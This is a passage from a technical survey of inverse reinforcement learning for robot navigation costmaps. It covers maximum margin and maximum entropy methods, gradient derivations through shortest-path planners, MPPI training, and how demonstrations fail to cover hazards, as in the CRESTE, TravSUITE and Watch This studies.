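With the learned map, Crusher drove slightly farther but over easier ground, and the total cost was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other. Engineers had also hand-designed the onboard cost function that produced these scores, so the scores partly measure how well two cost functions agree. Two courses are a small sample, but LEARCH maps later guided more than 600 kilometres of officially monitored driving. For the regression, linear functions with a few decision trees worked best overall, while more flexible functions tended to overfit.

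These maps came from overhead images, which showed the whole terrain at once to both the person drawing the paths and the learner. Ratliff and colleagues left partially observed environments to later work.

### Giving every path a probability

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from driving data that was noisy and imperfect. Their model doesn't require the expert's path to win. It gives every path a probability that falls exponentially with its cost:

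$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{-C(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{-C(\tau')}.$$

Training chooses the costs that make the expert's recorded paths most probable under this distribution, so the loss for each path is $-\log P(\tau_E) = C(\tau_E) + \log Z$. If the cost is linear in the features, the fitted distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution that matches the average features of the expert's driving.

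The gradient follows from a small change. Raising the cost of one move by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ raises $C(\tau_E)$ by $\epsilon$ times the number of times the expert made that move. It also lowers $\log Z$ by $\epsilon$ times the average number of times that paths drawn from $P$ make it. So

$$\frac{\partial(-\log P(\tau_E))}{\partial c(x,u)} = \mu_{\tau_E}(x,u) - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, \mu_\tau(x,u),$$

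which is the expert's visitations minus the learner's expected visitations. The margin method compares the expert with a single planned path, whereas this one compares her with an average over all paths. The same difference appears in papers that use rewards, but there it is the gradient of the log-likelihood, so training has to climb it. With costs, training has to descend. Copying a formula from one convention into code written for the other makes the robot avoid whatever the expert liked.

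The formula gives a derivative with respect to each cell's cost, regardless of how the software computed that cost. If a neural network computed it, backpropagation, the standard procedure for training such networks, can use this derivative to compute derivatives for the network's weights. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, introduced this extension, which DeepMaxEnt uses. The problem is convex for linear costs, as Arora and Doshi note, but not for networks.

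*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls the causal version the most popular formulation of IRL. The causal and non-causal versions differ only when the same control can have different outcomes, so they agree in most of the navigation work here, which uses a deterministic motion model.

Summing over all paths takes the most computation. Implementations usually compute the sum by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the cost-to-go of every cell from its neighbours until the values converge. A second pass then computes how often the learner would visit each cell.

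Because maximum entropy IRL sums over paths, its result also depends on the number of routes. Suppose an expert driver can follow a trail, which offers one route at a cost of 7, or cross a field, which offers ten routes at a cost of 8 each. Maximum entropy IRL gives the trail a probability of $e^{-7}/(e^{-7} + 10e^{-8}) = 0.21$, while a Boltzmann policy over the cheapest route of each kind gives it 0.73. To match drivers who took the trail 73% of the time, maximum entropy IRL would have to raise the cost of each field route to about 10.3. A robot planning with those costs would leave the trail only once the trail's cost rose by 3.3, compared with 1 under the Boltzmann fit. Which fit is right depends on how the drivers chose. If they compared the trail with the field as a whole, the number of routes across the field should not matter.

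### Differentiating a shortest path

Wang and colleagues use the Boltzmann policy over the cost-to-go $Q$, so they need only the cheapest path for each control. To train it, they have to know how $Q$ changes when the cost of a cell changes. Their first step is to write the cost-to-go as a minimum over paths:

$$Q_t(x_t,u_t) = \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}(x_t,u_t)} \sum_{x,u} c(x,u)\, \mu_\tau(x,u),$$

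where $\mathcal{T}(x_t,u_t)$ contains the paths that start with control $u_t$ and end at the goal.

Suppose the cheapest path costs 12 and the next cheapest 12.5. If the cost of one move on the cheapest path rises by 0.1, that path still wins and $Q$ rises by 0.1. If the cost of a move elsewhere rises, $Q$ stays the same. The derivative of $Q$ with respect to the cost of a move is therefore the number of times the best path $\tau^*$ makes that move:

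$$\frac{\partial Q_t(x_t,u_t)}{\partial c(x,u)} = \mu_{\tau^*}(x,u).$$

With positive costs, a lowest-cost path never repeats a move, so the derivative is 1 for each move on the path and 0 for every other move. When two paths tie, the software can use either.

A larger change breaks the prediction in one direction only. If the cost rises by 0.6, the planner switches to the other path and $Q$ rises by just 0.5. In general, for any new costs $c'$,

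$$Q(c') \le Q(c) + \sum_{x,u} \mu_{\tau^*}(x,u)\,\big(c'(x,u) - c(x,u)\big),$$

because the old path is still available at its new price. $Q$ is thus concave in the costs, and $\mu_{\tau^*}$ is a supergradient. Wang and colleagues call it a subgradient, citing a lemma in which the minimum of convex functions is convex. This lemma is false, as $\min(x,-x) = -|x|$ shows. Ratliff and colleagues had stated the rule correctly in 2006, for a maximum, and their later paper describes the minimum as concave.

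The wrong name does not change the numbers, but it hides a difference between the objectives. In the margin objective, the minimum has a minus sign, which makes the whole expression convex for linear costs. The loss of Wang and colleagues for a single step, where the expert took control $u^*$, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{Q(u^*)}{\alpha} + \log \sum_{v} e^{-Q(v)/\alpha}.$$

The first term is concave in the costs and the second is convex, so their sum is generally neither. Training can end in a poor local minimum even with a linear cost, and the convergence guarantees for convex problems do not apply.

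The derivative of this loss with respect to each cost-to-go is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q(v)} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\big(\mathbb{1}[v = u^*] - \pi(v)\big),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[v = u^*]$ is 1 for the expert's control and 0 for the others. Multiplying by the derivative of $Q$ and adding up over the controls gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c(x,u)} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\mu_{\tau^*(u^*)}(x,u) - \sum_{v} \pi(v)\, \mu_{\tau^*(v)}(x,u)\Big].$$

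This is again the expert's visitations minus the learner's. However, the expert's visitations here follow the lowest-cost path after her recorded control, which may differ from the path she drove.

The gradient in the 2020 paper and in Wang and colleagues' later journal version lacks a minus sign. Both papers give the derivative of $\log \pi(u^*)$ with respect to $Q(v)$ as the indicator minus $\pi(v)$, when it should be the negative of that. Code that followed the printed formula would make the expert's choices less probable with every step. Their own code probably doesn't have this error, because in the journal version they programmed only the derivative of $Q$ by hand and left the rest to automatic differentiation.

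A single A* search backwards from the goal computes all the necessary values. In the journal version, the search stops only when it has settled every neighbour of the robot's current cell, so each $Q$ is exact. The earlier version also uses cells that the search has reached but not settled, where the value is only an upper bound.

### One training step on the two routes

The two-route example shows how this gradient changes the parameters. Suppose the current parameters are $p = 0.01$ and $l = 100$, with $\alpha = 1$. The short route then costs $4 + 0.01 \times 99 = 4.99$ and the long one costs 7. The expert took the long route. The policy gives that route a probability of $1/(1+e^{2.01}) = 0.118$, so the loss is 2.14.

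To reduce the loss, training has to make the short route more expensive. The derivative of the loss with respect to that route's cost is $-\pi(\text{short}) = -0.882$. The software can raise the cost through the collision cost $l$, through its logarithm, or through the hidden cell's log-odds $h$ in the map. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial l} = -0.882\,p, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log l} = -0.882\,p\,l, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = -0.882\,(l-1)\,p(1-p).$$

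The table shows one step of ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, changing one parameter at a time. The last column gives the number of steps until the two routes cost the same.

| Trained parameter | Derivative | Value after one step | Short route then costs | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l$ | −0.009 | $l = 100.0009$ | 4.99 | about 290,000 |
| $\log l$ | −0.88 | $l = 109.2$ | 5.08 | 9 |
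| $h$ | −0.86 | $p = 0.0109$ | 5.08 | 10 |

Wang and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps according to the size of its recent gradients. This only narrows the gap, because Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so $l$ would need about 2,000 steps and the other two about 11 each.

If training can adjust both the map and the collision cost $l$, the engineer's choice of parameter for $l$ determines how much each one changes. With $l$ itself as the parameter, nearly all of the correction goes into the map, and training makes the routes equal in cost at $p = 0.03$ and $l = 100$. With $\log l$, the map and the cost share the correction and end near $p = 0.017$ and $l = 174$. Both results explain the expert's choice equally well, so we can't tell from that choice which is right. But in front of a visible rock, the first robot would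 accept a detour of up to 99 extra moves, and the second up to 173. Training the map separately on recorded hits and misses before fitting the cost would avoid this ambiguity.

On a real map, training changes $h$ for a cell only indirectly, through the sensor parameters $\psi$. These parameters affect every cell that a beam crosses, so making this cell look more dangerous can make many others look more dangerous.

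The example can also be used to test the code. Raising $l$ from 100 to 101 lowers the loss from 2.136 to 2.127, a change of −0.009, which matches the derivative. If the minus sign were missing, the code would return +0.009. Checking a few derivatives this way takes minutes and catches most sign errors.

### Which planner to train with

On a 100-by-100 grid, Wang and colleagues' A* search took 0.6 milliseconds and value iteration took 14. On a 16-by-16 grid, they took 0.02 and 0.2 milliseconds. A* ran as C++ code on an ordinary processor and value iteration ran as neural-network layers on a graphics card. The ratios therefore depend partly on hardware and programming, and the growth in time with grid size is more informative. The later version timed the whole prediction of one control. Going from 16-by-16 to 64-by-64 cells raised that time from 2.7 to 3.1 milliseconds with A*, and from 5.8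 to 19.7 with DeepMaxEnt. Value iteration does most of its computation on ground that the robot has never seen, where the costs are guesses.

The training set for the large maps had about 460,000 recorded moves. The map changes after each move, so the software has to plan again every time. At the measured speeds, one pass through the data takes under 5 minutes of planning with A* and 1.8 hours with value iteration if the searches run one at a time.

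Another approach is to build the planner out of differentiable layers and compute the gradients by automatic differentiation. Value iteration networks do this for value iteration, and path integral networks do it for a sampling-based controller. Training then has to backpropagate through every round of planning. The shortest-path derivative avoids this because it can be computed from the final path alone.

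Grid planners are fast partly because they ignore how vehicles move. A path on a grid can turn 90 degrees within one half-metre cell. The all-terrain vehicle near Pittsburgh has a wheelbase of 3 metres in its motion model and a steering limit of 0.52 radians, so its turning radius is at least 5.2 metres. If the training planner takes a shortcut that the vehicle could not drive, the loop raises the cost of good ground on the inside of the bend, as if the expert had chosen to avoid it.

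Triest and colleagues avoid this by training with model predictive path integral control (MPPI). This planner samples many control sequences, simulates the resulting paths, and averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with lower costs. In training, it drew 2,048 sequences of 7.5 seconds and refined the average ten times. The same weights are used to estimate the learner's visitations, with each simulated path counting towards the cells it crosses in proportion to its weight. The difference between these visitations and the expert's path gives the maximum entropy gradient.

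Triest and colleagues report 0.3 seconds per training sample, compared with 0.9 seconds for Zhu and colleagues' method, which approximates a car's steering, and 2.0 seconds for Zhang and colleagues' method, which ignores it. The 2.0-second figure comes from Zhang's own paper, where the method ran on a graphics card, so this comparison isn't like for like either. MPPI is much slower than A*. At 0.3 seconds each, 460,000 samples would take 38 hours, but Triest and colleagues need fewer because each of their samples is a whole window of driving instead of a single move.

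Longer windows have a drawback under partial observability. The software computes the costmap from lidar data collected by the start of the window, but the expert kept looking during the 7.5 seconds that followed. If she swerved in the sixth second around a ditch that came into view in the fifth, training fits the cost function to that swerve using a map that doesn't contain the ditch. Wang and colleagues evaluate each control on the map available at that moment, which removes this particular mismatch but requires many more planner calls.

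On an ordinary costmap, MPPI still can't account for costs that depend on speed. In *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation*, Alavilli, Song and colleagues (2026) replace the costmap. They first train a driving controller in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. This training also produces a value function, which estimates how much reward the controller will collect from a given situation. MPPI then scores each point on a sampled path by its distance to the goal minus this estimate, so it favours ground the controller can handle.

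On 64 simulated test routes, the vehicle exceeded the vertical jerk limit 23 times and the pitch limit 12 times, compared with 387 and 84 times for a standard MPPI planner. The jerk comparison favours the new method, because its reward penalised jerk and the standard planner's cost did not. The pitch result is stronger evidence, since the standard planner's cost did include a pitch term. However, the method doesn't learn preferences from an expert. Human driving supplied only the training routes, and the authors chose by hand how much weight the reward gives to damage, jerk and progress, so the method still has the problem of choosing weights that IRL was supposed to solve.

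For a slow robot that can turn on the spot, A* with the Boltzmann loss is a sensible default because it is fast enough to replan after every reading. For a fast car-like vehicle, MPPI's realistic turns are probably worth the extra hours of training. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends margin methods when one reward function is clearly better than the alternatives, and maximum entropy when several remain plausible. The consistency of the demonstrations is a good guide to which method to use. The margin method suits consistent demonstrations, such as paths that someone drew carefully on a map. Hours of ordinary driving by several people are less consistent and need a model that allows for mistakes.

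Training has to reproduce the quirks of whichever planner the robot will use. Many planners widen obstacles by the size of the robot, or average the costs in a window around it. Ratliff and colleagues point out that the visitation counts then have to cover every cell in that window. Otherwise, training corrects the cost of the cell under the robot's centre, even though a bush beside its wheels may be the cause.

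### Signs of a failing fit

An occasional rise in the loss is not in itself a bad sign, because maximum margin planning uses a step size fixed in advance and single steps often increase the objective on the way to a minimum. It is more worrying if the gap between the expert's path and the planned path stops shrinking while the costs keep falling.

The usual cause is a demonstration that no cost function can explain. Suppose an expert crosses a uniform meadow in 12 steps when 10 would do. Every cell has the same features, so the shortest path always has the lowest cost. Without the margin, the gradient for the meadow's cost is $12 - 10 = 2$ whatever that cost is, so each round lowers the cost further. Ratliff and colleagues found such slight detours in a large share of human examples. In one example, a needlessly wide path across grass lowered the cost of grass so far that the planner could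 no longer reproduce a second expert path, which it had matched when trained differently. Methods that maximise likelihood have a milder form of this problem and lower all costs, as they did for the inconsistent expert at the fork.

To correct this, Ratliff and colleagues divide each path's visitations by their overall size before subtracting. In the meadow, both paths then give the same normalised count, so the gradient is zero. Where the paths cross different terrain, the normalised gradient still points in a direction that reduces the original objective. Training with this correction gave better results on held-out paths than training without it.

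They also tried comparing the planner's path with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around the expert's path, rather than with the expert's exact path. This allows for small errors from an unsteady hand or a slightly narrow gap, and it improved results as long as the corridor was not too wide. It also makes the objective non-convex, but they found that the solutions were all satisfactory with more than a few examples.

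A different failure occurs when an expert passes a tree on the left and the right side is just as good. If the planner goes right, training raises the cost of the ground there for no reason. Triest and colleagues reduce this problem by using short windows, since the end of a 7.5-second window often lies on the expert's side of the tree. An engineer can check for the problem by plotting the expert's visitations minus the learner's on the map. Patches of opposite sign on either side of an obstacle suggest that the expert and the learner chose different sides. Large areas of zero difference are a separate concern, because neither path went there and training did not constrain their cost.

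Training can reduce the loss and still make the robot navigate worse. When Wang and colleagues let training adjust the two parameters of their simplest cost instead of fixing them, the model predicted 62.1% of the expert's moves on 100-by-100 maps, up from 42.2%, but its success rate in test runs fell from 100% to 84.4%. The expert knew the whole map and could pass close to obstacles safely, so a cost that imitates the expert more closely may not be cautious enough for a robot with a short-range lidar.

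## Demonstrations and the situations they leave out

A competent driver does not hit walls or drive into ravines, so recordings of her driving contain almost no direct evidence about the worst ground. Training raises the cost of such ground only when the planner's route crosses it and the expert's does not. Once the planner's routes avoid the ground, its cost stops rising, however bad the ground is.

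### Why the cost of a ditch stops rising

Suppose a ditch cuts across the short route in plain view. The short route costs $3 + l$, where $l$ is the cost of entering the ditch, and the detour costs 7. The expert always takes the detour. With a Boltzmann policy and a temperature of 1, the robot takes the short route with probability $1/(1+e^{\,l-4})$, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $l$ is minus this probability. The derivative shrinks from −0.5 at $l = 4$ to −0.0025 at $l = 10$, so learning slows as $l$ grows. Starting from $l = 4$ with a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent reaches 8.6 after 1,000 steps and 13.2 after 100,000. Margin training stops at $l = 8$ if all four moves of the short route count towards the margin.

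If the expert goes around a puddle in the same way as the ditch, both get the same cost. With $l = 13.2$, the short route costs 16.2, so the robot drives into the ditch at a site where the way round takes 17 moves.

*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) reports a similar weakness in real data. Thirteen people drove a golf cart for more than 120 kilometres on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England. The learned costs were blurred around obstacles, which the paper attributes to people driving mostly in the middle of the path. To test the costs, the researchers added artificial paths that ended in collisions and set a cost threshold strict enough to reject all of them. At this threshold, the best of three networks also rejected 21% of the paths that people had driven, another network rejected all of them, and a hand-written cost rejected 44%.

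That last network had looked good at imitation, with an MHD from the drivers' paths of 0.230, against 0.200 for the best network and 0.284 for the hand-written cost. So a cost can reproduce ordinary driving well and still fail to separate a safe path from a crash. The imitation scores are probably too favourable as well, because the researchers split overlapping segments at random into training and test sets. The dataset has over 25,000 segments of about 15 metres, or some 375 kilometres, which means that the segments overlap.

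### Cells that neither path visits

The gradient is zero in cells that neither the expert nor the planner visits, so the cost there depends entirely on how the network generalises from cells where the gradient is not zero. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, describe the result as noisy areas and artificial obstacles. Lidar makes this worse because its points thin out with distance, so paving 12 metres away has different features from the same paving at 3 metres.

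They also found false obstacles starting about 13 metres from the vehicle, the length of their demonstrations. The gradient was not zero here because the planner's paths sometimes reached that far and the expert's never did, so training kept raising the cost. They accept this as a way of setting how far to trust the sensors, but a robot that plans further ahead would steer around obstacles that don't exist.

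To remedy this, they first trained the network to reproduce a hand-written cost, which gives every cell a target, and then refined it on the demonstrations. This pretraining lowered MHD from 0.218 to 0.182, while the hand-written cost alone scored 0.286. The hand-written cost blocked any cell with a large range of heights, so it wrongly marked slopes and underpasses as impassable and could mark stairs as passable. In the examples shown, the refined network had learned that slopes are passable and stairs are not. However, the demonstrations can correct the hand-written cost only near where somebody drove, so its mistakes elsewhere may remain.

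Other researchers have picked a value for unvisited ground. According to Triest and colleagues, Lee and colleagues push its cost to zero to remove the artefacts. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as suitable for highways, where there is little static detail to learn. Off road, it looks dangerous for methods with non-negative costs, because zero is the lowest possible cost and an unvisited ravine would have a lower cost than the best trail.

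TravSUITE instead errs toward treating unvisited ground as unsafe. Besides the costmap, it learns a map of the highest safe speed in each cell, and Triest and colleagues add a small number of unvisited cells to the training data with a target speed of zero. Many of those cells are safe to drive on, which is a reason to keep their weight small.

An engineer can also pull the learned cost towards a prior guess. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) tested this on a grid, with a guess that marked a random half of the obstacle cells as costly. A moderate pull brought the learned costs closer to the true ones but hardly changed the resulting policy, so a test of behaviour alone would have missed the improvement. Too strong a pull suppressed the cost of obstacles that the demonstrations rarely touched.

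### Learning from GPS tracks

*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* treats unvisited ground as unknown. People uploaded its 1,130 kilometres of tracks to OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project. The researchers removed stationary stretches and walking, and checked each track against satellite images. About two thirds of the remaining distance lies more than 5 metres from any mapped road or trail, so the tracks add a good deal to the existing map.

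Nobody knows which vehicles made them. A motorbike's track through a wood is weak evidence for a heavy robot, and the paper argues that IRL does not apply at all, because it needs a model of the driver. The method assumes only that the driven ground was passable. For each cell, a network predicts the probability $\hat p$ that the cell lies in a corridor people would drive between a given start and goal. The main loss is

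$$\mathcal{L} = q\,R_P^{+} + \big|\,R_U^{-} - q\,R_P^{-}\,\big|,$$

where $R_P^{+}$ is the average of $-\log \hat p$ over driven cells, and $R_P^{-}$ and $R_U^{-}$ are the averages of $-\log(1-\hat p)$ over driven and unvisited cells. The number $q$ is the estimated share of cells that belong to such corridors.

Suppose $q = 0.1$ and the network outputs 0.9 for the driven cells, 0.9 for a tenth of the unvisited cells and 0.01 for the rest. Then $R_U^{-}$ is 0.239, and a method that treated all unvisited ground as bad would penalize the network by that full amount. The formula subtracts $q R_P^{-} = 0.230$, which leaves 0.009. It therefore barely penalizes the network for predicting that some unvisited ground is good.

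The same network also outputs the traversability map that the planner uses. To see what influences this map, the researchers compared 73 pairs of routes between the same endpoints, one followed by many tracks and the other by few. The table gives the difference in average traversability between the busy route and the quiet one.

| What trained the map output | Difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing directly; tracks trained the route output | 0.019 |
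| Roads and tracks as examples of good ground | 0.035 |
| Rules based on slope, height changes and laser intensity | 0.124 |
| Both | 0.200 |

The paper takes the first row as confirmation that tracks alone are not enough, but the second row is better evidence. In the first row's version, no part of the loss reached the layers that produce the map, so the map could hardly have been informative. In the second, the map output had only good examples to fit, and a map with high values nearly everywhere fits them well. Hand-written rules about terrain supplied much of the contrast.

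On 356 test tracks averaging 412 metres, paths planned on the full map came within 61 metres of the human track, measured where the two were farthest apart. A hand-designed formula retuned for each site came within 68 metres. In field trials on four routes, a Warthog robot needed 2 interventions with the map and 14 with only its short-range planner. These trials support planning with overhead data, but no robot drove with an overhead map made by another method, so they don't show that learning the map caused the improvement.

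### How much to record and where to cut it

Systems that rely on the robot's own sensors have needed far less driving. Triest and colleagues used one to four hours, and *CRESTE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) used three hours from parks, town centres, residential streets and campuses. The number of real choices in the recordings probably matters more than the number of hours, and it depends on how the engineer cuts the recordings.

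Engineers usually set the goal at the end of each segment, as in the 7.5-second windows used in 2023. Segments of fixed duration cover less distance when drivers slow down on difficult ground. A 7.5-second window covers 75 metres at 10 metres per second, but less than 8 metres at 1 metre per second among rocks, which leaves hardly any choice of route. TravSUITE therefore uses 50-metre segments, whatever the speed.

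Even 50-metre segments can be too short to show how costly a large hazard is. Suppose an expert drives halfway round the edge of a circular swamp with a radius of 100 metres. She covers 314 metres when the straight line is 200, so a metre of swamp must cost at least 1.57 times as much as a metre of its edge. If her drive is cut into 50-metre segments, the data still include the whole detour, but the straight line between the ends of each segment is 49.5 metres. Each segment therefore shows only that swamp costs at least 1% more than edge. With 15-metre segments, the bound falls to 0.1%.

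The same effect hides needless detours, which is why short segments are often recommended for careless experts. But short segments also hide necessary detours, such as one around a swamp. Longer segments keep the evidence of both, but they include choices that the expert made after seeing things that aren't on the map. The GPS study could use stretches of 200 metres to 1.5 kilometres because overhead data covers the whole route from the start.

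Looking at other drivers is a better way to find out whether a detour had a reason. If five people independently leave the straight line at the same place, they probably had a reason. If only one does, an engineer can ask her why or leave the segment out. Standing still is easier to deal with. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier and colleagues deleted repeated positions so that a parked vehicle would not count as a preference for the ground under it.

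### The branch the expert did not take

If both branches of a fork are good and the expert takes the left one, a single recording also contains no evidence in favour of the right one. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026) use a planner to supply this missing evidence. They measured traversability around recorded drives, extended these measurements to whole satellite images, marked steep slopes as impassable, and planned paths from each recorded position to goals in all directions. They then trained a network to predict from the camera image which headings lead to a good route.

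Two versions of the network were tested on an all-terrain vehicle over five courses totalling more than 1.5 kilometres. The version trained on demonstrations alone needed 6 interventions and took 519 seconds, compared with 2 interventions and 326 seconds for the version also trained on the planner's paths. The demonstration-only version often scored good side routes too low and failed to leave the main trail. The extra paths may not explain the whole difference, because the two versions also used different loss functions to account for demonstrations not labelling the untaken headings.

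The added paths are only as good as the satellite map, and they include only good routes. To learn to avoid the ditch, the training software also needs an example of someone taking a bad route.

### Paths that people mark as bad

Nobody has to drive into a ditch to provide that example. In CRESTE, a person looks at a recorded scene and marks paths that the robot should not take, called counterfactual demonstrations. Training has three phases:

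1. The software fits a cost to the expert's driving alone.
2. It plans paths with this cost. Where they diverge from the expert's, it generates ten alternatives by pushing three points on her path to one side or the other and drawing a smooth curve through them. A person who can see the camera image marks the bad ones, usually one to five per scene.
3. The software fits the cost again from scratch, using both the expert's paths and the marked ones.

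Zhang and colleagues repeat the second and third phases until the planned paths look right. The network that turns images into a map stays fixed throughout, so the marks affect only the small network that turns the map into costs.

The objective starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices in which the probability of preferring one option grows with its advantage over the other. The expert's path should beat a mixture of a marked path and the robot's own. The practical version drops the probability and minimises the difference directly. In terms of costs it is

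$$\mathcal{L} = C(\tau_E) - \beta\, C(\tau_S) - (1-\beta)\, C(\tau_\pi),$$

where $\tau_E$ is the expert's path, $\tau_S$ a marked one and $\tau_\pi$ the robot's own. The derivative with respect to a cell's cost is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c(x,u)} = \mu_{\tau_E}(x,u) - \beta\,\mu_{\tau_S}(x,u) - (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\tau_\pi}(x,u).$$

With $\beta = 0$, this is the gradient from the previous section. Zhang and colleagues use $\beta = 0$ in the first phase and $\beta = 0.5$ in the third. They write the weight as $\alpha$, and in part of the derivation $\alpha$ multiplies the robot's own path instead of the marked one. The two versions are equivalent at 0.5, but in the first phase the wrong one would leave only marked paths, which don't exist yet.

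In the ditch example, a marked path through the ditch adds −0.5 to the derivative at every step, whether or not the planner still goes there. After 1,000 steps at the same learning rate, $l$ is about 55 instead of 8.6. The gradient would shrink toward zero in the original Bradley-Terry form, but nothing in this loss stops $l$ from rising further. Only the length of training and an added penalty on the learned function limit the cost. The mark therefore establishes that the ditch is bad, but the size of its cost depends largely on the engineer's settings.

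### The trials of CRESTE

Zhang and colleagues tested CRESTE on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, at six urban sites, two of which were also used in training. At five sites, they compared it with other methods, running each method twice on a route of roughly 100 metres. At the sixth, they compared only versions of CRESTE with different sensors. The figures below are simple averages of the intervention rates at the five sites.

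| Method | Interventions per 100 metres |
|---|---|
| CRESTE | 1.8 |
| CRESTE without inpainting | 4.2 |
| CRESTE without marked paths | 7.4 |
| CRESTE without either | 10.9 |
| PACER+G, learned terrain costs plus geometry | 10.7 |
| Geometry only | 10.8 |
| ViNT, a pretrained navigation network | 11.0 |
| PIVOT, a vision-language model | 27.4 |

The marked paths helped more than inpainting did. Zhang and colleagues report that the marks reduced interventions by 70% at familiar sites and 69% at new ones, and the averages here give a 75% reduction overall. Without the marks, a system trained on three hours of expert driving was only moderately better than one that used geometry alone.

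In a longer trial on an unfamiliar urban trail, CRESTE drove 1.9 kilometres with one intervention. PACER+G, the best competing method, needed 48 interventions in 1.3 kilometres before it ran out of time. Each method made this trip once.

All the methods used the same separate module for avoiding obstacles, so these numbers are not collision rates. Operators mostly stepped in when the robot broke a convention, for example by leaving the sidewalk. The trials are therefore good evidence that a robot can learn such conventions from marks, but weaker evidence about walls and ditches, which the module would have handled for every method. PIVOT's poor result is also not evidence about the vision-language models of 2026, since it ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, and long delays between queries hurt its performance.

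### What the marks cost and whose judgement they carry

Marking scenes takes less time than driving the robot and doesn't risk damaging it. If a person needs 20 seconds per scene, 1,000 scenes take about five and a half hours. The annotator also works from the robot's camera and depth readings, which largely avoids the problem of an expert who knew more than the robot, but she can't mark a hazard that the camera didn't show.

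An annotator's mark applies to a whole path, though the fault may lie in only two of its cells. If a marked path covers 18 cells of sidewalk, one metal grating and one curb, training raises the cost of all 20 cells. The expert's driving lowers the cost of sidewalk again. If she never crossed a grating, nothing lowers the cost of gratings, and the robot may learn to avoid them because of a curb. Marking only the faulty stretch would prevent this, but would take the annotator more work per scene.

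The software makes the alternatives by bending the expert's path, so they also stay near it, and a ravine 30 metres to the side still remains unmarked.

People also disagree about what counts as bad. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, recorded 225 runs by 15 people who remotely steered a ground vehicle over the same terrain. The operators traded speed against safety differently, and the system adjusts its costs using each operator's answers to a questionnaire about their preferences. A cautious annotator would presumably mark as bad a path close to a wall that a bolder one would accept, and with a single annotator the learned cost would reflect that person's attitude to risk. Having two people mark the same hundred scenes would show how much this matters.

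This bias can also affect the results. In the CRESTE trials, operators intervened when they judged that the robot was about to do something undesirable. If operators and annotators shared a view of good behaviour, as people in one laboratory may well do, the robot was scored by the same standard it had learned from the marked paths. A delivery company with other preferences might count interventions differently.

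### Collisions as training data

In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 200,000 steps in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Nine tenths of the steps came from runs that reached the goal, and one tenth came from runs that ended in a collision. An already trained controller, rather than a person, drove the robot in both kinds of run.

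The method trains a value function on both successful runs and runs that crashed. The policy that drives the robot copies actions only from the successful runs, weighted by the value function. Collision data made up 1.5% of each training batch for the value function. The table shows results over three simulated rooms, with the spread between runs.

| Training | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
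| Successes and failures in separate roles | 85.3% ± 2.5 | 10.9% ± 1.6 |
| Successes only, same algorithm | 83.3% ± 2.9 | 12.3% ± 2.7 |
| Successes only, copying the actions | 82.2% ± 4.0 | 13.1% ± 3.7 |
| Successes and failures mixed together | 80.8% ± 3.9 | 14.8% ± 3.0 |

The order is plausible, but adding failures properly lowered collisions by only 1.4 percentage points, which is less than the spread. The comparison with naive mixing also removes the reduced share of collision data, so it changes two things at once. The paper reports that the new method avoided collisions on two real robots where the others crashed or got stuck, but it gives example trajectories instead of counts.

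For learning costs, it is useful to treat a crash as evidence about a place rather than as an action to imitate. A recorded crash could enter the CRESTE objective as a marked path. However, Wang, Cheng and colleagues set the penalty for a collision by hand, as Huang and colleagues did for highway driving, so their method does not learn how bad a crash is.

### Corrections from the safety driver

A robot makes its own mistakes during testing, and a safety driver usually intervenes just in time. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest adapting DAgger, a method in which the learner drives and an expert then says what to do in the situations it reached. In a version for learning costs, each intervention would supply two paths from the same spot, in a situation the original recordings left out. The path the robot was about to follow would be the bad example, and the path the driver took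 instead would be the demonstration.

The labels need to be sorted by the reason for the intervention before training. Sivaprakasam and colleagues counted interventions both when their vehicle was about to enter impassable terrain and when it committed to a dead-end route. In the second case the ground was fine, and marking it as bad would teach the robot to avoid good trail. Zhang and colleagues left out interventions made to give way to traffic, which are also unrelated to the terrain. Recording the driver's reason, even with a single keypress, would make this sorting possible.

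Interventions also become scarce as the robot improves. At its average rate, CRESTE without marked paths would need about 140 interventions over 1.9 kilometres, whereas the finished system needed one. Interventions are therefore most useful early on, and information about the rarest hazards will still have to come from marked paths, simulation or hand-written rules.

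## Clearance, unseen space and risk in the learned cost

A robot that has identified a tree as bad ground still has to decide how far to stay from it, what to assume about the ground behind it, and how much weight to give a small chance that the map is wrong. Drivers handle all three with safety margins. A planner only adds up costs, so the cost function has to express each margin as a cost that the planner can weigh against extra distance.

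Clearance, the physical distance from a wall, has to come from the terrain costs. The score margin of maximum margin planning doesn't provide it, because that margin is measured in cost and the robot's planner doesn't use it after training. If the expert passed 20 centimetres from a wall, a larger score margin would only widen the gap in cost between that path and the alternatives.

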